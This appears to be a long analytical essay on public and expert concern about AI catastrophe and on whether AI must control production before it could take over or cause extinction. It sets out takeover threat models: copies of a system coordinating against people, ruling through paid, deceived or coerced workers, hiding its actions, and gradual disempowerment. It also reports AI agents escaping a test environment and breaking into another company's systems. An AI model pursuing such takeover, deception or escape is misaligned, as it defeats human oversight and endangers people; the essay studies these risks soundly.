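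The Politico survey offered more answer choices. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that another 15 per cent thought the risk very small, 7 per cent saw none and 15 per cent couldn't say.

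Some of these answers are probably not very deep. In its second poll in April 2023, YouGov first asked 1,000 people whether they were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, and 43 per cent were. When it then asked about particular causes, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about extinction from any cause, so naming a cause must itself make people more likely to say they are concerned. The figure for AI was again 46 per cent, even though YouGov had moved or removed the questions that critics thought had primed people in the first poll. The result is therefore fairly robust to where the question appears in a survey, but it doesn't show that 46 per cent of Americans were worrying about AI before they were asked.

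For judging whether concern is growing, then, changes in one question are worth much more than the level of any of them.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Public First asked the same questions of more than two thousand people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US). According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, so Americans aren't unusual. But when YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose after the September warnings.

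### People worry, but rank other things higher

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI off their list.

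One explanation is that people who say extinction is likely don't really believe it. Another is that they believe it but see nothing they could do. A truck driver in Minnesota, interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), mentioned the *Terminator* films and said he had no way to control where AI was going. People also tend to treat distant or shared dangers this way. Few list nuclear war among their main political issues either, although it comes first when pollsters ask about extinction.

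Support for action on AI looks stronger in polls that ask only about AI, because respondents can call it a priority without ranking it against other issues. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. In the Politico survey, 48 per cent would pause development and 31 per cent would continue it.

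People's behaviour also suggests that their worry is mild. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons still use AI every week. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. Anthony Downs expected attention to move on from a problem when most people don't suffer from it themselves, and AI is close to meeting that condition.

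People can lose this concern more easily because it is a low priority for them, and few have organised their votes or their lives around it. Its low priority may also make it easier to revive. The figure rose from 36 per cent in late 2024 to 43 per cent within about seven months, before any of the incidents that made news in 2026.

### Jobs and control

Much of what pollsters record as concern about AI is concern about work. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen in every series that spans a year or more:

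| Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew (over the next 20 years) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup (over the next 10 years) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac (no period given) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

The Quinnipiac figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). YouGov (2026) covered a shorter period and found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63 per cent expected fewer jobs.

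People worry much less about their own jobs than about employment in general. In YouGov polls from July 2023, 2024 and June 2025, about 35 per cent of American workers worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. In the spring of 2026, it was 36 per cent. The share barely changed in nearly three years, while AI systems improved a great deal and people became more pessimistic about employment overall.

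Worry about AI taking control is harder to measure. In the spring 2026 survey, 57 per cent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 45 per cent about the replacement of jobs. But declining oversight includes cases far short of an AI takeover, such as a bank letting software refuse loans. The ABC poll listed extinction alongside job losses, and 33 per cent of people saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 65 per cent for job losses.

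CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same two weeks later.

If automation puts many people out of work but no system escapes control, concern about AI could grow while fear of an AI takeover shrinks. Support for safety rules might last even then. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, found that people backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures it was testing in August included requiring companies to have a "kill switch" and tightening export controls on chips.

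### What researchers think

The best repeated survey of specialists comes from AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson in 2019. It asks people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences how likely it is that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 5 per cent in 2022 and 5 per cent in 2023, the last from 2,778 researchers. (About one in six of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer.)

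Over the same years, the share of researchers who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research rose from about half in 2016 to about 70 per cent in 2022 and 2023. A researcher can give the same probability as before and still want more safety research, because the systems have become more capable or because the date seems nearer.

AI experts are much more positive than the public about AI overall. When Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited. Among the public that year, 11 per cent were more excited and 51 per cent were more concerned. This suggests that the public isn't simply following the experts, though it may have followed the most worried ones, since they make news.

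Some of the people most worried about AI work or have worked at the companies building it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who quit in September 2026 because he thought AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within a decade. These two people don't represent the profession, but they show that knowing current systems well hasn't reassured everyone.

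### Governments and companies, 2023 to 2026

Institutions act for their own reasons, so their actions on AI are a poor measure of how worried people are, though a better measure of whether that worry has consequences.

In 2023, concern about advanced AI seemed to have many supporters. After two open letters that spring, President Biden signed an order in October requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

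In early 2025, governments started to talk about AI as a race they might lose. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute went on testing models, so the change was partly in name. Concern about AI causing human extinction was near its lowest point in YouGov's polling that winter, so politicians who dropped the subject weren't defying the public.

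Competition also weakened the companies' own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a cautious company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less cautious one. But a promise to pause only when well ahead has little force in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

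The mood changed again in the summer. In July, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into another company's computer systems. At first, neither company knew. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic did this within months of giving up its pledge, and it was responding to an event rather than following a rule.

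In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step. The other two depend on rivals, which is also why the pledge failed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a competing company, both said they agreed. Later that month, after a further incident, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

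The politics of AI no longer follow party lines very neatly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington that month headlined by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, once a senior adviser to Trump. Sanders had also proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Trump refused to slow AI development. He has called the warnings a hoax and argues that China would gain from any delay. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

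In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 31 per cent of Americans approved of how Trump was handling AI, and that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job.

### Is the fear good for business?

Many people suspect AI companies of promoting fear of advanced AI because the companies gain from it. There are several versions of this claim, and each needs different evidence.

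One argument is that fear works as advertising. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may focus only on the power.

Another is that frightened politicians will pass rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z, argued in 2023 that sincere campaigners for AI rules were giving cover to business leaders who wanted protection from competition. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said much the same that year about large technology firms that would rather not compete with free software. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. (Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that strict rules might burden, so it has interests here too.)

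A third version comes from critics of the industry. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the pause letter of March 2023 by arguing that talk of an imaginary future distracted from harms AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

The companies did have something to gain, and their conduct has given people reasons for distrust. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI while, as Time reported, OpenAI lobbied European officials to soften their AI law. The following year OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill. This record casts some doubt on the companies' sincerity, but also on the theory that they want heavy regulation to keep rivals out, since OpenAI argued against such regulation when it was proposed.

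Concern about advanced AI also predates the business of selling it. Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for more than a decade before companies could sell chatbots. In a February 2015 blog post, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. This history doesn't prove that every later warning was honest, and even a sincere belief can be convenient for the person who holds it.

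Actions that hurt a company's own interests are better evidence of concern than statements. Pausing training sets a company back against its competitors, and disclosing that its product broke into another company's computers is poor advertising. Still, OpenAI had little choice about the disclosure once the other company had found the break-in, and a short pause could hurt a company less than a strict law would.

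Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In a 2025 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or jobs, and participants remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence about the public, although reading a headline is a brief experience. It is weak evidence about governments, because legislators, unlike survey respondents, have to divide limited time among issues.

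When Engagious told people that they should worry about AI because Musk, Altman and Amodei did, liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. So if the companies are running a campaign of fear, it isn't persuading a large part of the country. Even if the companies profit from the fear, it could still be correct. But their profit would be a reason to disregard their word and look at evidence that others can check.

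### What could keep the concern going, or end it

The summer's incidents probably raised concern, but little polling covers the period. Pew's last round was in June, and the latest YouGov figure in the table is from the spring. Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026. According to The Straits Times, 39 per cent of 1,277 respondents called it negative in September. That was the highest figure so far, but it was only three points above August's, which is within the margin of error. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

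More incidents could work either way. People may get used to them, as they have to stolen passwords, if each one ends without anybody being hurt. On the other hand, an accident needn't kill anyone to have lasting effects. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had no detectable effect on local people's health, yet it hardened opposition to nuclear power, and for more than thirty years American regulators approved no new reactor for construction. (Orders had already collapsed for economic reasons, so the accident deserves only part of the credit or blame.)

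Laws stay in force even when the public loses interest in their subject. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union sets requirements for the most capable models. Each law creates officials whose job is to read the reports, which will also give journalists material. The White House accord is much easier to abandon than these laws.

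Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. They have expertise, colleagues and salaries, so they will not all leave when news coverage fades. They will keep studying the possible danger after others lose interest, which is valuable if it is real, but they also have a personal stake in concluding that the danger is real. Much of their funding has come from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so a change of mind there would matter more than most shifts in public opinion.

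**An investment bust** could reduce concern about AI. In the poll from February 2026, 54 per cent of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI. If investors come to agree, there will be fewer new models to impress or frighten people, and much less news about AI. AI research went through long slumps after earlier booms, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and few people feared AI then because it didn't work well. A bust today might have a smaller effect, because hundreds of millions of people already use the products. After internet shares crashed in 2000, people kept using the internet, and companies that survived grew into some of the largest in the world.

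Failed predictions should reduce concern by an amount that depends on how confident they were. If Hubinger thinks there's a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, he considers a decade without one much more likely, and such a decade would be only weak evidence against his estimate. It would be strong evidence against someone who had said catastrophe was nearly certain by 2030. The public may ignore this difference. The 17 per cent of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity gave no date, so no particular year will prove them wrong, but their concern could still fade as time passes.

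Pew has asked its question for five years and YouGov for three, but the cycles Landau-Taylor describes last for decades, so rising concern now is what his theory would predict at this stage. In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of national problems and asked which three the government should give most attention to. The share choosing air and water pollution rose from 17 per cent that year to 53 per cent in 1970, a steeper rise over five years than Pew has recorded for AI. By 1980 it had fallen by more than half, a decline that the first two polls gave no reason to expect.

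## Must AI control production before it is dangerous?

The robots in Čapek's play begin to die out after they kill the people who made them. Today's AI systems would run into trouble much sooner, since people also supply their electricity. Many critics conclude from this that the danger is far off. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair.
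2. A system that destroyed those people, or lost their help, would stop.
3. So AI cannot defeat humanity until machines can replace the people who sustain it.

Both premises are true today, though how long the machines would keep running is uncertain. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a system that depends on people could still destroy them and then fail itself. The argument also has to assume either that the system would avoid destroying itself or that it would stop running before it had defeated them. The meaning of "defeat" matters too, because a system might need much less independence to do terrible damage, or to rule people, than to outlive them.

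The most developed version of the argument comes from biology. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment so that it can't survive. They think none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its energy and chips rather than competing with it for them, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. They add that a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people, as people need the plants that make oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity.

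The essay accepts that this could change if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and cable-laying. A superintelligent system might then decide that people were a drain on resources. But the essay does not expect such an economy in the foreseeable future, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and it describes each major step towards one as a chance for people to intervene.

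The comparison with oxygen gives a reason for AI to keep people alive, but not for it to leave them in charge. People depend on chickens for much of their food and keep more than 20 billion of them, but the chickens have little control over how they live. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of danger from models of populations and ecosystems.

### Serious harm

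Software can do serious damage while depending entirely on people. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update had no goals and ran on other people's machines. The AI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 also ran on hardware that people maintained.

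Richards and colleagues doubt that a rogue superintelligence would cause human extinction, but they agree that AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for example if a government built it into an automated nuclear force. They think flawed systems of modest intelligence are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause such deaths. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is only a list of conditions on a tape.

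AI's dependence on people limits how long some kinds of harm last, because people can switch a system off once they find the problem. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, though technicians spent days repairing the machines by hand. But switching off a computer wouldn't stop an epidemic or recall a missile, so this dependence gives almost no protection against harm on that scale.

### Could human-level systems win?

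Lasting control is a harder case. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI wouldn't need to be able to invent new weapons, hack almost anything and outwit everyone, as the superintelligence imagined in much of the writing about lasting control can. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks whether AI systems could win if they all attacked people, leaving aside whether they would want to.

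His argument is about numbers. He supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. From a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020, he takes figures for how much computing it would need:

- Training the system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
- The computing used for training could therefore run a single copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
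- Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

That is around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so their numbers might reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people, so we should worry about the copies too.

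The result depends on training costing vastly more than running. If a developer reached human-level AI with a thousandth of the training and each copy cost the same to run, the money spent on training would run about 300,000 copies. That is the workforce of one large company, though the copies could still earn money to pay for more. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more basic objection in Palladium, pointing out that Cotra admitted in her report to analysing a "relatively unrealistic" path to advanced AI because it was simpler. Karnofsky also says he is simplifying. The exact number probably deserves little weight, but a developer can copy a trained system far more cheaply than it can train a new one.

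People have made several objections to his argument:

Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could still recruit people, operate robots and weapons remotely, and earn money to pay for whatever else they needed.

**People could unplug them.** He accepts that this would make it harder for AI systems to attack. They would need computers that were safe from shutdown, perhaps on property officially owned by a human ally, or they would have to hide their activity on a company's own servers. If they became strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

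**Rival systems would keep each other in check.** He thinks that this is a reasonable answer to many fears about new weapons, but that it doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people.

There would probably be warning signs, but he notes that civil wars have them too, and people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they think they can win.

Karnofsky shows that AI systems would be dangerous if they united, but he assumes that they would unite, even across rival developers. His argument depends mostly on this assumption. He starts from the premise that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Copies of one model might coordinate easily, because they came out of the same training and may have the same goals. Systems from competing developers might have goals as different from each other's as from ours, and one of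 them could gain by exposing a plot.

His answers also rely heavily on human help. Someone has to own the building, connect the power and replace failed parts, and 300 million remote workers can't do that remotely. He therefore makes a decent case that AI could take power while people still do the physical work, but a much weaker case that it could manage without them.

### Ruling people who still do the work

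Rulers have nearly always depended on the people they ruled. By 1860, slave owners in the American South relied on the labour of nearly four million enslaved people, and slavery had lasted there for two centuries. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, administered some 300 million people in India with a mostly Indian army. The workers and soldiers could have stopped either system if they had all refused at once, but it was dangerous to refuse alone.

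A conqueror that depends on its subjects also has reason to rule them instead of destroying them. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940. German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. This isn't a very close match for AI, since the occupation lasted only five years and Germany already had an army on Dutch soil, while an AI system would have to get its soldiers and police from somewhere. But the example shows that gaining control takes far less killing than extinction.

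Takeovers sometimes fail because they depend on people who refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared a new government under an official named Wolfgang Kapp. Trade unions called a general strike, which cut off transport, water and electricity, and many civil servants refused to follow orders. Kapp gave up after four days. However, everyone knew there had been a coup and whom to strike against. People might never have such an obvious moment to refuse an AI system that gained influence through ordinary companies and ministries.

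AI could keep people working by paying, deceiving or coercing them. Paying them would probably be easiest. People already maintain power lines for wages without asking what the electricity is for. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people who have lost their jobs move to special economic zones for very high salaries and build factories there, following an AI system's instructions through phones and glasses. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work on that scenario, and in her introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with him, Luisa Rodriguez describes unskilled workers coached by phone as a possible step before robots take over.

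Deception and coercion have clearer weaknesses. A deceived worker may find out, and coercion takes enforcers, whom the system must also pay, deceive or coerce. Richards and colleagues consider the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power plants for it. They answer that society should prepare for this as it does for phishing, by training people and developing software that detects manipulation. Such training and software could help against lies, but they wouldn't do much about an employer who pays on time and seems legitimate.

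There's another gap in the precondition argument, which is that it counts only what AI needs from people. If hospitals, food distribution and the power grid came to rely on AI, switching it off would kill people, so they would hesitate to do it. Cotra has defined thresholds that help here. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three points in the automation of any sector:

| Threshold | What it means |
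|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something, however badly |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output |

Farming shows the difference between depending on machines and being able to do without people. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but by 100 per cent without people, because tractors don't farm by themselves. Farming therefore hasn't reached even adequacy, despite its dependence on machines.

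The precondition argument is mostly about adequacy, the point at which machines could keep going alone. Bargaining power depends more on whether humans or AI would lose more from a break between them, which is closer to parity. Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial once AI reached supremacy in producing AI, because every country would by then rely wholly on an automated military. But takeover could become possible well before then.

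AI could plausibly gain lasting control before it could run production alone. Its position would be less secure than a self-sufficient system's, because people could still learn what was happening and stop working.

### Losing influence slowly

Work gives people political power. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run the trains, and people have used that dependence to win rights. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women, partly because of what they had done in the war. If machines produced most goods and did most of the fighting, governments and companies would need fewer people's cooperation, and strikes and tax revolts would threaten them less.

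Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this argument in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they can't function without human participation, so replacing people could make these institutions serve human interests less well, even if no AI system plotted against anyone. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick expects AI that works as intended to corrode liberal democracy. He thinks AI only has to amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital, and that this could happen while living standards rise.

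Competition could have the same effect. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher and one of Kulveit's co-authors, suggests in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the underlying problem may be more social than technical. Even if developers knew how to build systems that served human well-being, they might instead build ones that maximise profit, because those would win customers and investment.

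In these accounts, people lose power through AI's control of production itself, rather than through a separate attack that requires such control first. People would also lose influence well before automation was complete. A miners' strike matters less when machines dig half the ore, and much less when they dig nearly all of it. The machines' owners would probably gain power first, which would be oligarchy rather than AI takeover. It could become takeover if the owners stopped understanding their businesses and approved whatever their AI systems recommended.

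But people can keep political power without producing much. Most pensioners don't work, but politicians in democracies are careful not to annoy them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one even though the state could collect enormous sums without relying on most people's work. Many other oil-rich states have never been democracies. This suggests that well-established rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped people win them.

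But the police, soldiers and judges who uphold those rights are still people, and they can refuse an unjust order. Automating the army might therefore threaten democracy more than automating every mine, even though the mines matter much more to whether AI can sustain itself.

### Extinction

The case that AI must control production before it is dangerous is strongest for extinction. Cotra links self-sufficiency to extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would be "taking themselves down with us". But she writes that people certainly shouldn't wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place.

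Her link gives a system a reason not to kill everyone too early, but only if the system values its own survival and correctly judges how much it depends on people. The usual argument, that AI systems would protect themselves because survival helps with almost any goal, doesn't apply to a system that can complete its goal in one final act, or to one that is carrying out the wishes of a person who wants everyone dead. A system might also be wrong about whether its robots could cope without people.

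Living things often destroy what they depend on. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, which had plenty of lichen to eat and no predators. By 1963 there were about 6,000 reindeer, and they had eaten most of the lichen. After a hard winter, only 42 were left in 1966. A superintelligence would presumably plan better than reindeer, but a less capable system with access to dangerous weapons might not.

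A second version of the precondition doesn't depend on what the system values. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND Corporation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

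They concluded that using all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. They did think engineered pandemics could pose an extinction threat, and some industrial gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable. But they thought using either to wipe out humanity would be immensely difficult.

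They identified four things that an AI system would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last is included because survivors would isolate themselves, and the system would have to keep acting against them after society had begun to collapse. It couldn't finish if it stopped when the power failed. This argument is better than the one from self-preservation because the need to keep running would hold back even a system that didn't care whether it survived.

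But it requires less than full self-sufficiency. Under Cotra's definition, AI systems must be able to go on multiplying indefinitely, while Vermeer requires only that they last long enough to reach the remaining people. Spare parts and stored fuel might keep them running for a few years. The gases are a partial exception even to Vermeer's requirement, because they would stay in the atmosphere for centuries after the system stopped, although producing enough of them would first require a large industry.

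The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND considered only three methods and assumed that AI would have to kill everyone directly. It argues that AI systems could take control first and cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. One reader complained that this changed the question, because RAND had asked about extinction, and another wanted a concrete example. The second complaint is fair, as the Observatory doesn't explain in any detail how AI would take control. But the order of events it proposes is coherent, because an AI system could use human workers to build the machines that eventually replace them.

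*AI 2027* follows this order. In its darker ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and by late 2029 leaders and managers are only pretending to do their jobs. The AI system kills almost everyone in mid-2030, once people have become an obstacle to its expansion. (This is a story, so it can't show that any of these events are likely.)

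On this account, extinction still comes after automation, but people lose the ability to prevent it about two and a half years earlier. That is a problem for the checkpoints in the Noema essay, which rely on people being free to intervene at each step. Checkpoints would work much better against a system that had not yet gained political influence, if governments and companies were willing to give up the profits from automating further.

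### How many people does AI need?

AI's dependence on people is a matter of degree, so in her debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra proposed tracking how many people it still needs. Her figure of tens of millions today is a guess, because nobody has made the detailed map of the production stack that she wants.

Any such count would depend on how large an AI population people must sustain and for how long, since keeping existing computers running for a year takes far fewer people than making new ones for a century. It's also unclear whether to include the farmers who feed the technicians and the doctors who treat the farmers.

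Cotra worries about the number of workers an AI system needs falling to thousands or hundreds, because the system might manage to recruit or coerce that few. It couldn't secretly recruit ten million people, about the population of Sweden, but five thousand is roughly the crew of one large aircraft carrier. Those workers might be loyal, frightened or well paid. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes futures in which "almost all" humans die as well as those in which everyone does. A system that needed only a few thousand people would no longer depend on the billions of others, so it could cause a catastrophe that killed almost everyone without destroying itself.

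She imagines an economy in which millions of robots do most of the work and people handle the odd jobs left over.

Lee doubts that so few people could do those jobs, because the jobs are so scattered. A person who can fix a machine in Chile can't help when another breaks in Taiwan. He isn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He also argues that if AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use a thousand unreliable humanoid robots instead and replace them as they broke. If that's right, the stage that worries Cotra might be very short, because once AI could manage with thousands of people, it would hardly need people at all.

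Some of their disagreement may be about what AI would have to sustain. Lee imagines a modern civilisation with many products, each with its own suppliers. AI systems that needed only chips, power and robots could abandon much of this. They could also move some of the remaining work closer together or stockpile materials from distant mines. That would reduce the number, though nobody knows by how much.

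Workers' bargaining power depends on their skills as well as their number. The only engineer who knows how to keep a chip factory running has a lot of it, while someone who follows instructions through an earpiece has very little, because almost anyone could replace them. If AI systems learned the engineer's skills, people would lose bargaining power even if the number of workers stayed the same.

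The precondition therefore applies to a fairly narrow form of the risk, in which AI systems deliberately kill everyone and carry on afterwards. Someone who expects full automation to take fifty years has good reason to expect that outcome to be at least as far off. They would need a separate argument to expect the same of AI takeover, since AI could rule through human workers, or people could lose their influence before automation was complete. AI could also cause serious harm without running any part of production.

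## What would machines have to do to build and maintain themselves?

To outlast people, machines would have to replace every part of the AI production stack before it wore out. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers after five or six years. A well-kept chip can last longer, but an AI population that couldn't make new chips would eventually shrink to nothing. Making chips takes a chain of industries on several continents, and people still work in every one of those industries.

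### From rock to wafer

A chip starts as quartz, a common mineral. A smelter heats lumps of quartz with coal and wood chips to about 2,000°C, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon about 99 per cent pure. Chemical plants then turn the silicon into a liquid compound, distil it, and recover silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Wafer makers melt this silicon, dip in a small seed crystal, and slowly pull out a single crystal about 30 centimetres across, which they slice and polish.

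The scarce material in wafer making is the exceptionally pure quartz used for crucibles. Wafer makers melt silicon in these crucibles because molten silicon picks up impurities from almost any other container. Most of the quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Cotra describes machines turning this quartz into wafers, but it mostly goes into the crucibles. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded the town and both mining companies stopped work. They restarted within weeks, after crews had repaired roads and power lines, and wafer makers had enough in stock to carry on. Machines on their own would need some way of coping with events like this.

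Mining is most automated where one company digs a huge amount of one material. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, with controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still service the vehicles, prepare explosives and deal with breakdowns. A small quartz mine has much less to gain from such a system. Later in production, workers in the smelters still drive the machines that stir the charge and drain off the metal. Computers control the growth of the crystal, but people load and clean the furnaces.

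### The chip factory

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer in layers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern and add new material, then repeat the process for the next layer. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months.

Projecting the pattern is called lithography. For the finest patterns, fabs use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines. Each machine produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. It has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers, and ASML's engineers install it and help keep it running. To make chips as people do now, machines would also have to make these lithography machines, including their mirrors, lasers and vacuum pumps.

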